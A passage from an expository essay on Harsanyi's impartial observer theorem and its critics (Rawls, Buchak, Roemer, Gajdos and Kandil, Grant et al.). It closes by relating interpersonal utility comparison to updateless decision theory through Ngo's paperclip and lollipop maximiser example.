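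Those who think that well-being and utility differ therefore have a principled position, but they have to let the moral ranking override a person's own attitude to gambles that affect only her. That is a serious drawback if the aim is a compromise between people who each want their own preferences respected. The parties to a compromise also don't need their utilities to measure well-being, because each cares about getting what she prefers, and utilities represent her preferences. They still need to know how one party's units of utility compare with another's.

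### Greaves's reassessment

The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She argues that the question of whether utility "really" measures well-being had no definite answer when Harsanyi wrote, because nobody had said precisely what the scale of well-being was.

In one of her analogies, Greaves compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. Ordinary usage settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means. A cube with sides twice as long needs a doorway twice as wide, whereas a cube with twice the volume needs one only about 1.26 times as wide. She thinks "well-being" was imprecise in much the same way before the 1940s. People could say which of two lives went better, and they could make rough comparisons of gaps, for example that a hundred dollars helps someone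 more when he is nearly destitute than when he is comfortable. But nothing they said picked out one exact scale.

On this view, Harsanyi picked a precise meaning for "well-being" that fits what people already said, and then asked whether utilitarianism was true in that sense. Physics textbook writers similarly chose one meaning for "mass", which after Einstein could mean either rest mass or relativistic mass.

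Sen and Weymark could answer this by identifying a different scale that ordinary talk about well-being had referred to all along. Greaves considers three candidates. If well-being is happiness, we might measure the gap between two states by counting the levels of happiness between them. This requires finitely many levels, and there is no particular reason why a gap with more levels should matter more. We might instead measure whatever quantity in the brain underlies happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, but nobody yet knows whether there is such a quantity. Or we might add up the contributions of health, housing, education and so on, but this works only if the value of each doesn't depend on the others, which is implausible. Utilities derived from lotteries have an advantage over the first two candidates. They come from judgments about which prospects are better for a person,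 so the gaps between them reflect how much the differences matter.

Greaves calls this part of her argument preliminary, and she agrees that the critics would be right if "well-being" definitely referred to some other scale. An economist who trusts her own sense of how large the gaps in someone's life are, as Sen did, will think that it does. I find it hard to see how such a person could

 convince a sceptic, though, since she has no test to offer beyond introspection.

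Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, agree with Sen about what the word means but still defend Harsanyi's conclusion. They start with a separate utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, based on the sum of individual utilities. They prove that anyone who meets the conditions of the aggregation theorem evaluates social states by a weighted version of that sum. Greaves objects that if "well-being" has no independent scale, the extra utilities in such proofs are uninterpreted mathematics.

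All of this concerns the spacing of one person's numbers. Greaves accepts the criticism of Harsanyi on comparisons between people but sets it aside. Harsanyi's theorems establish at most weighted utilitarianism, and in the example with A and B the outcome depends on the weights.

### How extended preferences fix the scale

Harsanyi answers the problem of units by saying that the observer has preferences about whom to be. These preferences determine the observer's scale, just as choices between lotteries determined the utility of a trip to Bangkok.

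Suppose an observer will be either person 1 or person 3, and must choose between A and B before he learns which. Let p be his chance of being person 3. For the first observer, A is better than B by 6 if he is person 1 and worse by 3 if he is person 3. He is indifferent when 6(1 − p) = 3p, which gives p = 2/3. For the second observer, A is worse by 9 if he is person 3, so he is indifferent when 6(1 − p) = 9p, which gives p = 2/5. If we knew the probability at which an observer switches from A to B, we could work out how he compares the two people's units.

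So each observer's scale follows from his own preferences, even though nobody can watch him act on them. Sen used this last point in an imaginary conversation. One speaker complains that he can't relate the other's welfare numbers to observed behaviour. The other replies that he can't do so with the first speaker's utilities for choices between people either, and that both sets presumably come from introspection.

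Harsanyi wanted all observers to agree, so a separate scale for each observer was not enough. His argument that they would agree depends on what it means to be in someone else's position. According to Mongin, the i in the pair (x, i) could stand for the person's name, a description of her preferences, or the causes of those preferences. Harsanyi chose the causes, so an observer who compares being the Muslim with being the Hindu is comparing life under the influences that shaped each of them.

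This choice avoids an objection that the economist Jerome Rothenberg raised in 1961. He argued that if an observer must take on another person's mind to judge her life, the observer is no longer the one judging. Harsanyi's observer can work out from psychology what a person with a certain history would want and how satisfied she would be without having to become her, much as a historian might.

Harsanyi argued that people with opposite tastes differ because different causes, such as upbringing or biology, have acted on them. In his view, the laws by which these causes produce tastes and satisfaction are the same for everyone, so a single function v(x, R) gives the utility anyone would get from situation x if the causes R had shaped their preferences. Observers who know the laws will all use this function, so they will agree on the numbers for being person 3 under A and under B. Harsanyi admitted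 that nobody yet knows the laws well enough to do this.

### Causes and objects of preference

The philosopher John Broome replied in 1993 that a cause of preference is not an object of preference. A cause is what makes someone prefer one thing to another, and an object is one of the things she compares. Harsanyi treats the causes of other people's preferences as further objects for the observer to compare. But the observer has a history too, and it causes his preferences between those objects.

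In Mongin's version of a fable by La Fontaine, a banker is rich and worried, and a shoemaker is poor and lighthearted. Both understand perfectly what each life is like and how each man came to be as he is. Yet each would rather be the other. Harsanyi can include the influences that made the shoemaker lighthearted in the description of the shoemaker's life, but the banker's longing for that life still comes from the banker's own past. If we added the banker's past to the description too, there would be more to compare, and whoever made the comparison would again have preferences shaped by his own past.

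Broome's argument did not persuade Serge-Christophe Kolm, a French economist whom Broome had also criticised, and Kolm published a reply in 1994. Mongin, who reports the exchange, looked for a different argument in the hope of settling the matter.

Mongin's own criticism concerns Harsanyi's step from utilities to preferences. Harsanyi's argument that observers will agree is about amounts of utility. Suppose his psychology is correct, and every observer can work out that the shoemaker's life satisfies the shoemaker's preferences to degree 7, while the banker's life satisfies the banker's to degree 5. They agree on this prediction, but it doesn't follow that any of them would rather be the shoemaker. An observer might prefer being an ambitious person who is seldom content to being an undemanding one who usually is, without getting any fact about the two men wrong. Harsanyi's observer argument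 needs agreement in preferences, because the equal chance premise defines the moral ranking by what the observer prefers.

We could drop preferences and let the numbers v(x, R) measure well-being directly. Observers might then agree for the same reason that they agree about people's heights. Mongin considers this the more promising way to defend agreement, but the observer argument would no longer be a theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result lets us derive utilities from preferences over lotteries, so it can't justify averaging utilities if we start from them. We would need another reason to maximise expected well-being behind the veil, and also a measure of well-being that allows comparisons between people, which is what we were trying to obtain.

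### May observers use different weights?

If extended preferences are real preferences, observers may reach different weights without either being mistaken. The two observers who disagree about A and B can both satisfy Harsanyi's four premises and know all the psychological facts, so the argument gives neither of them a reason to change his mind.

Everyday comparisons narrow the range of weights that an observer can defend. Most people agree that a hundred dollars usually helps a poor person more than a rich one, so an observer whose units implied the opposite would need to justify them. But such judgments are too rough to determine whether person 3's factor is 1.5 or 2.5, and the ranking of A and B depends on whether the factor is above or below 2.

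If the numbers measure well-being, there may be a single correct set of units, and an observer who used another would be mistaken. But the veil of ignorance doesn't reveal those units, so the observer would have to know them already.

The economist Prasanta Pattanaik suggested in 1968 that society could combine the observers' different moral rankings by applying Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to them. Each observer's ranking would count as one person's preferences, and the social ranking would be a weighted sum. Mongin doubts that a unanimity condition designed for people's interests should apply to their moral judgments. The proposal also brings back the original difficulty, because the theorem doesn't fix the weights, so we would have to decide how much one observer's moral units count against another's.

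Parties who want a compromise therefore need a further rule for putting their utilities on one scale, even if each reasons correctly from behind the veil. An updateless agent would need one too.

### Roemer's result

Roemer (2001) found that adding enough information to settle the scale leads to a conclusion many people would reject. Harsanyi's analysis by itself yields a family of social rankings. In *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*, Roemer adds further information about people to Harsanyi's framework, together with an Axiom of Neutrality, and proves that only one ranking remains. Under that ranking, resources should move from disabled to able people.

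Lerner's case of dividing 100 dollars between two people is simpler than Roemer's model but shows how this can happen. One person gets a utility of √y from y dollars and the other gets 2√y. These functions represent the same preferences over gambles with money, since one is twice the other. An observer who knows only those preferences can therefore choose any units for each person's utility. If he counts the first person's utility as a·√y and the second's as b·√y, his best choice is to give the first person a²/(a² + b²) of the money. With a = b this is 50 dollars, with a = 1 and b = 2 it is 20, and with a = 2 and b = 1 it is 80. All of these answers are compatible with Harsanyi's premises.

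Now suppose we learn that the first person has a disability and, because of it, gets half as much good from any sum of money as the second person. That fixes the units at 1 to 2, and the observer chooses 20 dollars for the disabled person and 80 for the other. Compared with an equal split, the disabled person's utility falls from about 7.1 to 4.5, and the other's rises from about 14.1 to 17.9. The observer accepts an even chance of the loss for an even chance of the larger gain, even though the disabled person was already worse off.

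How the observer divides the money depends on how a disability affects the value of extra money. If it lowered the disabled person's utility by a fixed amount but left the benefit of each further dollar unchanged, he would divide the money equally. He would give that person more if money for a wheelchair did them more good than it could do anyone else, but he never gives anyone extra simply because they are worse off.

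In *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008) extended the criticism by introducing "objective empathy", which supplies the comparisons between people that Harsanyi's model lacks. With that addition, both Harsanyi's veil of ignorance and a different one proposed by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin lead to distributions of wealth that conflict with giving priority to the less able. Roemer concluded that the veil is the wrong tool for studying distributive justice. A utilitarian could instead accept these distributions, and someone who finds them intolerable could reject a premise, such as the observer's attitude to risk.

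A later reply, *Taxation behind the Veil of Ignorance*, offers a model in which the conflict disappears behind a thicker veil, where the chooser knows less. Lerner's planner is a simple case, because she divided the money equally only because she didn't know which person got more from it.

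## Equal chances and attitudes to risk

Observers who accept the original numbers for the three people (10, 4 and 1 under arrangement A, and 4 each under arrangement B) can still disagree about which arrangement is better. Harsanyi's observer prefers A because he gives himself a one-third chance of being each person and ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is 5 for A and 4 for B. Critics have rejected both assumptions, and dropping either one can make him prefer B.

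### Rawls and the maximin rule

The political philosopher John Rawls named the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people, the "parties", choosing principles for their society's basic institutions without knowing their own class, talents or aims. According to *Prospect utilitarianism and the original position*, his veil also hides their attitude to risk and the particular circumstances of their society. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, quotes Rawls's conclusion that the parties "have no basis for probability calculations".

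Parties without probabilities can't work out an average. Rawls has them use the maximin rule instead, which ranks options by their worst outcomes. The worst outcome is 1 under A and 4 under B, so they choose B. For a whole society, the rule leads to Rawls's difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

Maximin also avoids part of the problem of comparing utilities. The parties need to judge which position is worst, but not whether person 1's gain of 6 is really larger than person 3's loss of 3. Rawls had them compare positions by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, because he doubted they could know what each person wanted from life.

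*The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that Rawls did not consider maximin the right rule for every uncertain choice. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) lists three conditions under which Rawls thought the parties would use it. They can't assign probabilities, they care little about gains above what the safest option guarantees, and the other options could leave them far below that level. With A and B, whether the last two conditions hold depends on what the numbers stand for. They are plausible if 4 is a free and decent life and 1 is serfdom, but not if 4 is a comfortable life and 1 is a slightly less comfortable one.

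In 1975 Harsanyi called the maximin rule "highly irrational". A third arrangement, C, shows why one might agree. It gives persons 1 and 2 a utility of 1,000 each and person 3 a utility of 3.9. Maximin still ranks B first, however much persons 1 and 2 gain. Rawls could reply that C doesn't meet his conditions for using maximin, since 3.9 is not far below 4, but the parties would then need another rule for cases like C.

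Harsanyi also thought that the parties could assign probabilities. According to the principle of insufficient reason, you should consider possibilities equally likely if you have no more reason to expect one than another. So each party would have a 1/n chance of being each of the n people in society. But the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. In a society of one rich person, nine middle-class people and 90 poor people, your chance of being rich is 1 percent if you count people and 33 percent if you count classes.

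Harsanyi defended counting people on the moral ground that equal chances give everyone's interests "the same a priori weight". But, as Mongin observed, this defence assumes equal weights from the start.

A wins unless person 3's weight is at least twice person 1's, so small errors in the probabilities would not change an expected-utility maximiser's choice, but having no probabilities could.

Chung tries to avoid the dispute by modelling an economy whose members differ in productive ability. He finds that if the differences are large enough, utilitarian institutions make everybody better off than Rawls's principles would. Parties who knew this could choose utilitarianism without assigning probabilities or having any particular attitude to risk. This doesn't help with A and B, because person 3 does worse under A. It also wouldn't help people who need a compromise, because they need one only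 when no option is best for everybody.

### Ignorance as a range of probabilities

Instead of choosing between equal chances and no chances, one can represent an observer's knowledge by the set of all identity lotteries that might be the true one. Gajdos and Kandil (2006), in *The Ignorant Observer*, rebuild Harsanyi's theorem in this way. If the observer knows the chances, the set has one member. If he knows nothing, it contains every possible assignment of chances, including one that makes him certain to be person 3. Under their axioms, a completely ignorant observer evaluates a social state by the formula

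V = θ × (lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (average utility)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Harsanyi's average corresponds to θ = 0 and Rawls's maximin to θ = 1. Arrangement A is worth 5 − 4θ and B is worth 4, so the observer picks B if θ is above 1/4.

Gajdos and Kandil interpret θ as the observer's attitude to imprecise information. Harsanyi treated complete ignorance as equivalent to known equal chances. They regard this as neutrality towards uncertainty and think reason doesn't require it. They think Rawls's position is no better justified, since he assumed extreme aversion to uncertainty. They recommend a value of θ strictly between 0 and 1, but their axioms don't determine which, so impartial observers can still disagree about A and B.

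In its most precise form, their theorem also puts everyone's utilities on one scale by setting each person's worst available prospect to 0 and best to 1, which affects the result. Suppose there are only persons 1 and 3, and A and B are the only possible social states. Person 1 now gets 1 under A and 0 under B, and person 3 gets the reverse. A and B each have value (1 − θ)/2, so they tie, even though person 1 had twice as much at stake on the old scale. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each person an expected utility of 1/2 and has value 1/2, so it is better than either A or B whenever θ is above 0.

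In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Stefánsson (2019) supposes instead that the parties have some idea of the probabilities but aren't sure of them. He gives the example of two coins, one that you know is fair and one that has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You may be equally confident that each will land heads, yet be willing to pay more for a bet on the first. In experiments, many students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives show this preference for known chances, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

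To see how it could affect the choice behind the veil, imagine an observer who considers two identity lotteries equally likely to be the true one:

| Chances of being persons 1, 2 and 3 | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 3.5 | 4 |

Overall he has a one-third chance of being each person, and A is worth 5 to him if he simply averages. If he dislikes not knowing which lottery he faces, he will value A at less than 5, because it is worth 6.5 under one lottery and 3.5 under the other. B is worth 4 under either lottery, so he will choose B if his dislike is strong enough.

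Stefánsson applies a theory he developed with Richard Bradley and concludes that ambiguity-averse parties would favour a form of egalitarianism in which how welfare is distributed affects the value of an arrangement. He acknowledges that a committed utilitarian could reverse the argument and conclude that rational parties are not averse to ambiguity. He also considers the possibility that the veil can't settle the debate because its results are so sensitive to modelling choices.

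An observer who chose B only out of aversion to ambiguity would go back to A if he learned that he had exactly a one-third chance of being each person. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) uses this to distinguish ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Buchak considers risk avoidance the better foundation for Rawls's difference principle.

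### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

Buchak's 2017 argument accepts equal chances and a common scale of utility, and changes only the rule for evaluating lotteries. Her rule starts from the worst outcome, which the chooser is sure to do at least as well as, and adds each possible improvement on it. With three outcomes u₁, u₂ and u₃, ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

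REU = u₁ + r(p₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and p₃ is the probability of getting u₃. The risk function r(p) is the weight the chooser gives to a benefit she has probability p of receiving. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a benefit with a probability of one half counts a quarter as much as it would if it were certain.

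Under arrangement A, the observer is sure of at least 1, with a two-thirds chance of 3 more and a one-third chance of a further 6. With r(p) = p², A is worth 1 + (4/9 × 3) + (1/9 × 6) = 3. Arrangement B is worth 4, because everyone gets 4.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-inclined, r(p) = √p | 6.9 | 4 | A |
| Expected utility, r(p) = p | 5 | 4 | A |
| Risk-avoidant, r(p) = p² | 3 | 4 | B |
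| Maximin | 1 | 4 | B |

The observer doesn't have to be very cautious to prefer B. Among functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, he switches to B when k reaches about 1.4. Maximin is the extreme case, in which any benefit that isn't certain counts for nothing. A risk-avoidant observer with r(p) = p² is less extreme. He values arrangement C, which gives two people 1,000 and the third 3.9, at about 447 and prefers it to B.

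Buchak's rule violates the independence condition, and therefore Harsanyi's sure-thing principle, so it can accommodate Allais's gamblers. Take someone who values money in proportion to its amount and has the risk function r(p) = p^1.2. When tickets 35 to 100 pay 2,400 dollars, she prefers the sure 2,400 to the gamble, which is worth about 2,398 to her. When those tickets pay nothing, the gamble is worth about 661 and the alternative about 658, so she prefers the gamble. Buchak thinks she is rational. In Buchak's view, how much someone values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is do not determine how she should trade off worse possibilities against better ones. A theorist who considers independence a requirement of reason will disagree, and will therefore reject the argument for B over A.

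If many risk functions are rational, the observer needs a way to choose among them. Buchak proposes one using the example of a friend whose shoulder injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might risk heat on your own shoulder. But if you don't know your friend's attitude to risk, Buchak thinks you should choose ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She infers that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Observers who all follow this principle will agree.

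This observer gives everyone's interests some weight, but more to people who are relatively badly off. In a society of three, r(p) = p² gives the worst-off person a weight of 5/9, the middle person 3/9 and the best-off person 1/9. The health economist Eric Nord found a similar ratio when he asked people to evaluate distributions of health. They gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off, although most of them were not equally cautious about risks to themselves. Buchak can explain this difference, since her principle requires more caution on a stranger's behalf than most people want for themselves.

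These weights depend on a person's rank, so parties to a compromise could not fix each party's weight in advance. Person 1 has a weight of 1/9 under A because he is the best off there, but would have 5/9 in an arrangement that put him last. The argument from the injured friend is also about choices made for someone else, so an agent choosing a policy for itself would need a different reason to be as cautious as possible.

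In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel objects that Buchak's use of the veil leads to choices that violate the unanimous preferences of rational people. In a simple example, Ann and Bob both have the risk function r(p) = p² and must choose between two options.

| | Ann | Bob | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 4 for certain | 10.1 for certain | 5.5 |
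| Risky option | 80% chance of 6, 20% chance of 0 | 10 for certain | 5.9 |

The risky option is worth 0.64 × 6 = 3.84 to Ann, so she prefers the safe one, and so does Bob. But an observer who has an even chance of being either of them, and who shares their attitude to risk, prefers the risky one. For Ann, getting 0 has a probability of 20 percent and a weight of 36 percent. For the observer, it has a probability of 10 percent and a weight of 19 percent. The 6 that Ann gets if she is lucky still ranks below Bob's 10, so the observer gives it the extra weight that goes to worse outcomes. This is a serious defect in a rule for compromise, because both parties would prefer the safe option.

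### Do the parties know the size of each class?

Under maximin, the parties need to know only how the worst-off class fares, but under Buchak's rule they also need to know how many people are in each class. Suppose an institution produces an upper class with a utility of 10, a middle class with 4 and a lower class with 1, and the alternative gives everybody 4. If 60 percent of people are in the upper class and 20 percent in each of the others, then with r(p) = p² the institution is worth about 5.1, and the observer chooses it. If the upper and lower classes swap sizes, it is worth about 1.7, and he rejects it.

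In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) argues that the parties could not have this information when choosing principles for a whole society. To predict the classes that would result from maximising average utility, they would need to know what wages people would accept for each necessary job, how they trade off work and leisure, and how much they envy one another. They would also have to predict labour markets in which some people have more power and information than others. Weithman calls this a conjecture that he can't prove.

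Buchak had anticipated the objection in her 2023 article. She asks us to imagine discovering laws of human behaviour under which a certain kind of institution always puts 60 percent of people in the upper class. She argues that the veil should hide facts that would bias the parties towards their own interests, such as their actual class, but that knowing the sizes of the classes wouldn't bias them in this way. If the sizes turn out not to matter morally, a good decision rule will ignore them, so the veil doesn't need to hide them.

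Weithman replies that the veil has purposes other than impartiality. Any laws of this kind would depend on a society's culture, technology and distribution of power, so the parties might choose different principles for different societies. They would also take for granted features that a principle of justice should let us criticise. For example, if workers' weak bargaining power enlarges the lower class, the parties would treat that as a fixed fact when choosing the principle. He allows that Buchak's method may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

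The objection also applies to Harsanyi's average, which depends on how many people hold each position. The objection is much weaker when the options are specific arrangements for known people, as with A and B, because each option's description then includes those numbers.

### Accidents of birth and life chances

Harsanyi and Buchak both treat a chance of being person 3 like any other chance. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010) drop this assumption in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*. They call identity lotteries "accidents of birth" and outcome lotteries "life chances". The observer faces accidents of birth as herself, but life chances as the person she imagines being.

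They therefore apply the independence condition separately to whoever faces the lottery. Each person satisfies it for outcome lotteries, and the observer satisfies it for identity lotteries. They also keep Harsanyi's principle of acceptance. With some technical assumptions, including that no available lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody, it follows that an observer with equal chances ranks prospects by

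V = (1/n) · [φ₁(U₁) + φ₂(U₂) + … + φₙ(Uₙ)]

Here Uᵢ is person i's expected utility from the outcome lottery, and φᵢ is an increasing function that may be curved. So the observer first works out what each person can expect, then transforms the result, and only then averages over people. The order matters, as the fair coin toss between A and B shows if every φᵢ is the natural logarithm:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average utility | Average logarithm |
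|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.23 |
| Arrangement B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Coin toss | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.42 |

The observer now ranks B above A, as would a rule that maximises the product of the three utilities, and ranks the coin toss above both. Harsanyi's observer can't prefer the toss to both arrangements, because the toss's average utility always lies between those of A and B.

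The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's approach leaves no room for this kind of fairness. A 2009 draft by Grant and colleagues gives the example of a single good that two people want equally. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between giving it to one of them outright and tossing a coin for it, because either way the observer has an even chance of being the person who gets it. A fair-minded person might prefer the coin toss, since it gives both people a chance. Grant and colleagues prove that the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth exactly when the functions φᵢ are concave, meaning that each extra unit of expected utility counts for no more than the last.

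The functions can also differ between people. Suppose one person is comfortable with a fifty-fifty gamble for the good and another finds it frightening. The observer might prefer to face the gamble as the comfortable person, even if she thinks winning would be equally good for both and losing equally bad. She uses the same function for everyone only if she doesn't mind which person she is when facing similar risks.

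In *The Impartial Observer under Uncertainty*, Berens and Chochua extend the theorem to people who disagree about the facts. Their observer takes on a person's beliefs as well as preferences. They apply the extension to four American soldiers in Afghanistan who, in 2005, had to decide whether to release goatherds who had discovered their position. The soldiers can agree on which outcomes are better but disagree on how likely the goatherds are to inform the Taliban.

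Ranking options by Harsanyi's plain sum of utilities is right if and only if the observer is indifferent between accidents of birth and life chances. Harsanyi did not state this indifference as a separate premise, but his expected utility premise implies it, because that premise covers mixtures of the two. So whether the observer should add up utilities, or some function of them, depends on whether this indifference is justified.

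Harsanyi argued in 1975 that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given each child an equal chance of being each individual, so a further coin toss is superfluous. But people never took part in such a lottery. Under arrangement A, person 3 gets 1 whatever the observer imagines, whereas a coin toss would give her a real chance of getting 4.

A more promising defence is his rule that the device producing the chances doesn't matter. An observer with extended preferences could treat each pair of a person and a social state as a prize, so it wouldn't matter whether a coin or her identity determined which one she got. Pattanaik noticed in 1968 that this combines several people's attitudes to risk into one. Someone who accepts the rule for her own gambles may still think it doesn't apply to a gamble she would partly face as somebody else.

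There is also a practical argument for indifference. An observer who averages logarithms prefers the coin toss to both A and B, so whichever one the coin selects, she will want to toss again. Harsanyi's observer doesn't have this problem. An updateless observer doesn't have it either, because she evaluates the whole policy in advance, and tossing twice gives everybody the same chances as tossing once. She can therefore abide by the first result, and the practical argument gives her no reason to be indifferent.

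## Ignorance of circumstances and ignorance of values

The agent in Nesov's puzzle knows that it wants money, and the only thing it doesn't know before the toss is how a coin will land. Harsanyi's observer doesn't know what he will want, because he may turn out to have anyone's tastes. An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned its situation, so it matters whether "its situation" includes its own values. If it doesn't, the agent resembles Vickrey's immigrant, who keeps his tastes whatever income he ends up with. If it does, the agent has to compare lives with different aims, as Harsanyi's observer does.

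Choosing in ignorance of one's circumstances differs from choosing in ignorance of one's values in whether anyone has to compare one party's utility with another's. The two are easy to confuse because in both the chooser agrees to lose in one case in order to gain in another.

### Two agents that know what they want

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an example of ignorance of circumstances, the simpler kind, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, his LessWrong notes. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. In world P it is the other way round. A paperclip maximiser, which wants only that there be as many paperclips as possible, finds itself in world L. A lollipop maximiser tells it that, before finding out which world they were in, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip maximisers in world P if they would give it all of theirs in world L. It now asks for the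 paperclip maximiser's resources. According to Ngo, under updateless decision theory the paperclip maximiser should hand them over.

He gave no numbers, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Both agents exist in either world, and each has one unit of resources, enough to make 10 units of the easy good or 1 unit of the hard good. Each agent cares only about how much of its favourite good exists, whoever makes it. The two worlds are equally likely.

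| | World L | World P | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, each agent works alone | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Paperclips, both make the easy good | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Lollipops, each agent works alone | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Lollipops, both make the easy good | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Under the pact, the paperclip maximiser gives up one paperclip in world L and gains ten in world P. If p is the chance of world L, it accepts when 10(1 − p) > p, which means p < 10/11. The lollipop maximiser gives up one lollipop in world P and gains ten in world L, so it accepts when 10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11. Both therefore accept when p is between 1/11 and 10/11.

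They don't have to agree on the chance. The paperclip maximiser could put it at 80 percent and the lollipop maximiser at 20 percent, and both would still accept. The range of chances that both would accept narrows as the advantage of the easy good shrinks. If the easy good were only twice as easy to make, p would have to lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and if the two goods were equally easy to make, neither would gain from the pact.

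Each agent compares amounts of the one thing it values, so neither has to decide whether a paperclip matters as much as a lollipop. If we triple the lollipop maximiser's utilities, it expects 16.5 alone and 30 with the pact, so it still accepts, and the paperclip maximiser's calculation doesn't change. Similarly, two farmers who insure each other against floods each weigh the grain they give up in a good year against the grain they gain in a bad one.

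The table treats twice as many paperclips as twice as good. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips would still accept the pact, since it expects a utility of about 2.24 with the pact and 2.08 without. An agent whose utility is the cube root would refuse, because it is more averse to the risk of having no paperclips and expects 1.36 with the pact and 1.58 without. But it would accept a milder pact in which each agent hands over half its resources. That leaves it with half a paperclip in world L and 15 in world P, for an expected utility of 1.63. So an agent's attitude to risk affects which pacts it accepts, but it doesn't need to know any other agent's attitude.

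As in Nesov's puzzle, payment makes sense only if the two decisions are linked. The paperclip maximiser gains from being the sort of agent that pays in world L only if the lollipop maximiser would have paid in world P because of this. Updateless agents and others disagree about whether the paperclip maximiser should still pay once it knows that it is in world L, where it cannot get the ten extra paperclips.

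### An agent that doesn't know what it will want

Now suppose everyone has always known that the world is L. The paperclip maximiser has nothing to gain from a pact, since there is no possible world P in which the lollipop maximiser would repay it. To find a reason for it to give up its resources, we would have to go back to before it knew it would want paperclips.

Imagine an agent with an even chance of becoming either of the two. It chooses one policy for both of them.

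| Policy in world L | Paperclips | Lollipops | Value if a paperclip counts as 1 lollipop | Value if a paperclip counts as 20 lollipops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes what it wants | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Both make lollipops | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Both make paperclips | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

The values are averages over the two agents it might become. The numbers 5.5 and 10 appear again with a different meaning. In the pact, the paperclip maximiser's 10 was an expected number of paperclips. Here the 10 is the average of what no paperclips are worth to one agent and what 20 lollipops are worth to another, so it has no meaning until we decide how to compare the two agents' utilities. If a paperclip counts for more than 10 lollipops, the best policy changes from making only lollipops to making only paperclips.

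A reader's comment on Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, describes such an agent. It has just woken up, has observed nothing, and has its utility function in front of it in a sealed envelope. It can open the envelope, or it can first commit to cooperate with every other agent that wakes up in the same position and is smart enough to notice the choice. The commenter thinks the agent should commit first, because such wide cooperation would probably raise total utility and therefore each agent's expected utility. The commitment would later stop it from killing another agent in its sleep to steal five dollars.

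The step from a higher total utility to a higher expected utility for each agent is a simple version of Harsanyi's argument. It works if the agent is equally likely to find each utility function in its envelope and all the functions are already on one scale. The choice of scale seems unimportant in the five-dollar example because almost any scale would count a life for more than five dollars, but the answer in the paperclip and lollipop example depends on the scale.

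People often have values that refer to the person holding them, such as wanting their own children to do well. Decision theorists call these values indexical, because what they refer to depends on who holds them. Dai points out that updateless decision theory implicitly assumes agents have no such values, although humans seem to. He considers what to do about this an open problem.

Indexical values make the two kinds of ignorance hard to separate. Suppose Alice's parent and Ben's parent each have one dose of a medicine, and each dose would add one year to Alice's life or ten to Ben's. Each parent wants "my child" to live as long as possible. If each treats their own child, Alice gains 1 year and Ben gains 10. If both doses go to Ben, he gains 20 and Alice gains none. A parent who didn't yet know whose parent they were would expect 5.5 years for their child under the first policy and 10 under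 the second. They would know their aim in those words, but learning whose parent they were would change which outcome they wanted. The shared wording also suggests a common scale, years of a child's life, which the paperclip maximiser and the lollipop maximiser lack.

### Ngo's proposal

Ngo came to this problem through UDT2, a later version of Dai's theory. He describes an agent that has reached a state of knowledge Y and has to make a decision with utility function U. The agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge X and, using only the expectations it had then, briefly searches for a policy P that does best according to U. It then returns to the present and does whatever P prescribes for Y.

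The earlier agent has less information and less time to think than the present one, but the same utility function. Ngo found this suspicious and asked, if you go back so far that you don't know who or where you are, "how are you meant to know ..."

Ngo's first remedy was to make the utility function an input to the policy. Instead of a policy P(Y), which assigns an action to each state of knowledge Y, the earlier agent chooses a policy P(Y, U), which assigns an action to each combination of Y and a utility function U that the agent might turn out to have. In the example, such a policy might be "in world L, make lollipops, whichever good you want." The earlier agent doesn't have a utility function yet, so it has to judge policies by all the utility functions it might have later. Ngo saw that this meant aggregating the utilities of different agents, and that there is no canonical way to do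 so, which is the difficulty economists had met in Harsanyi's argument.

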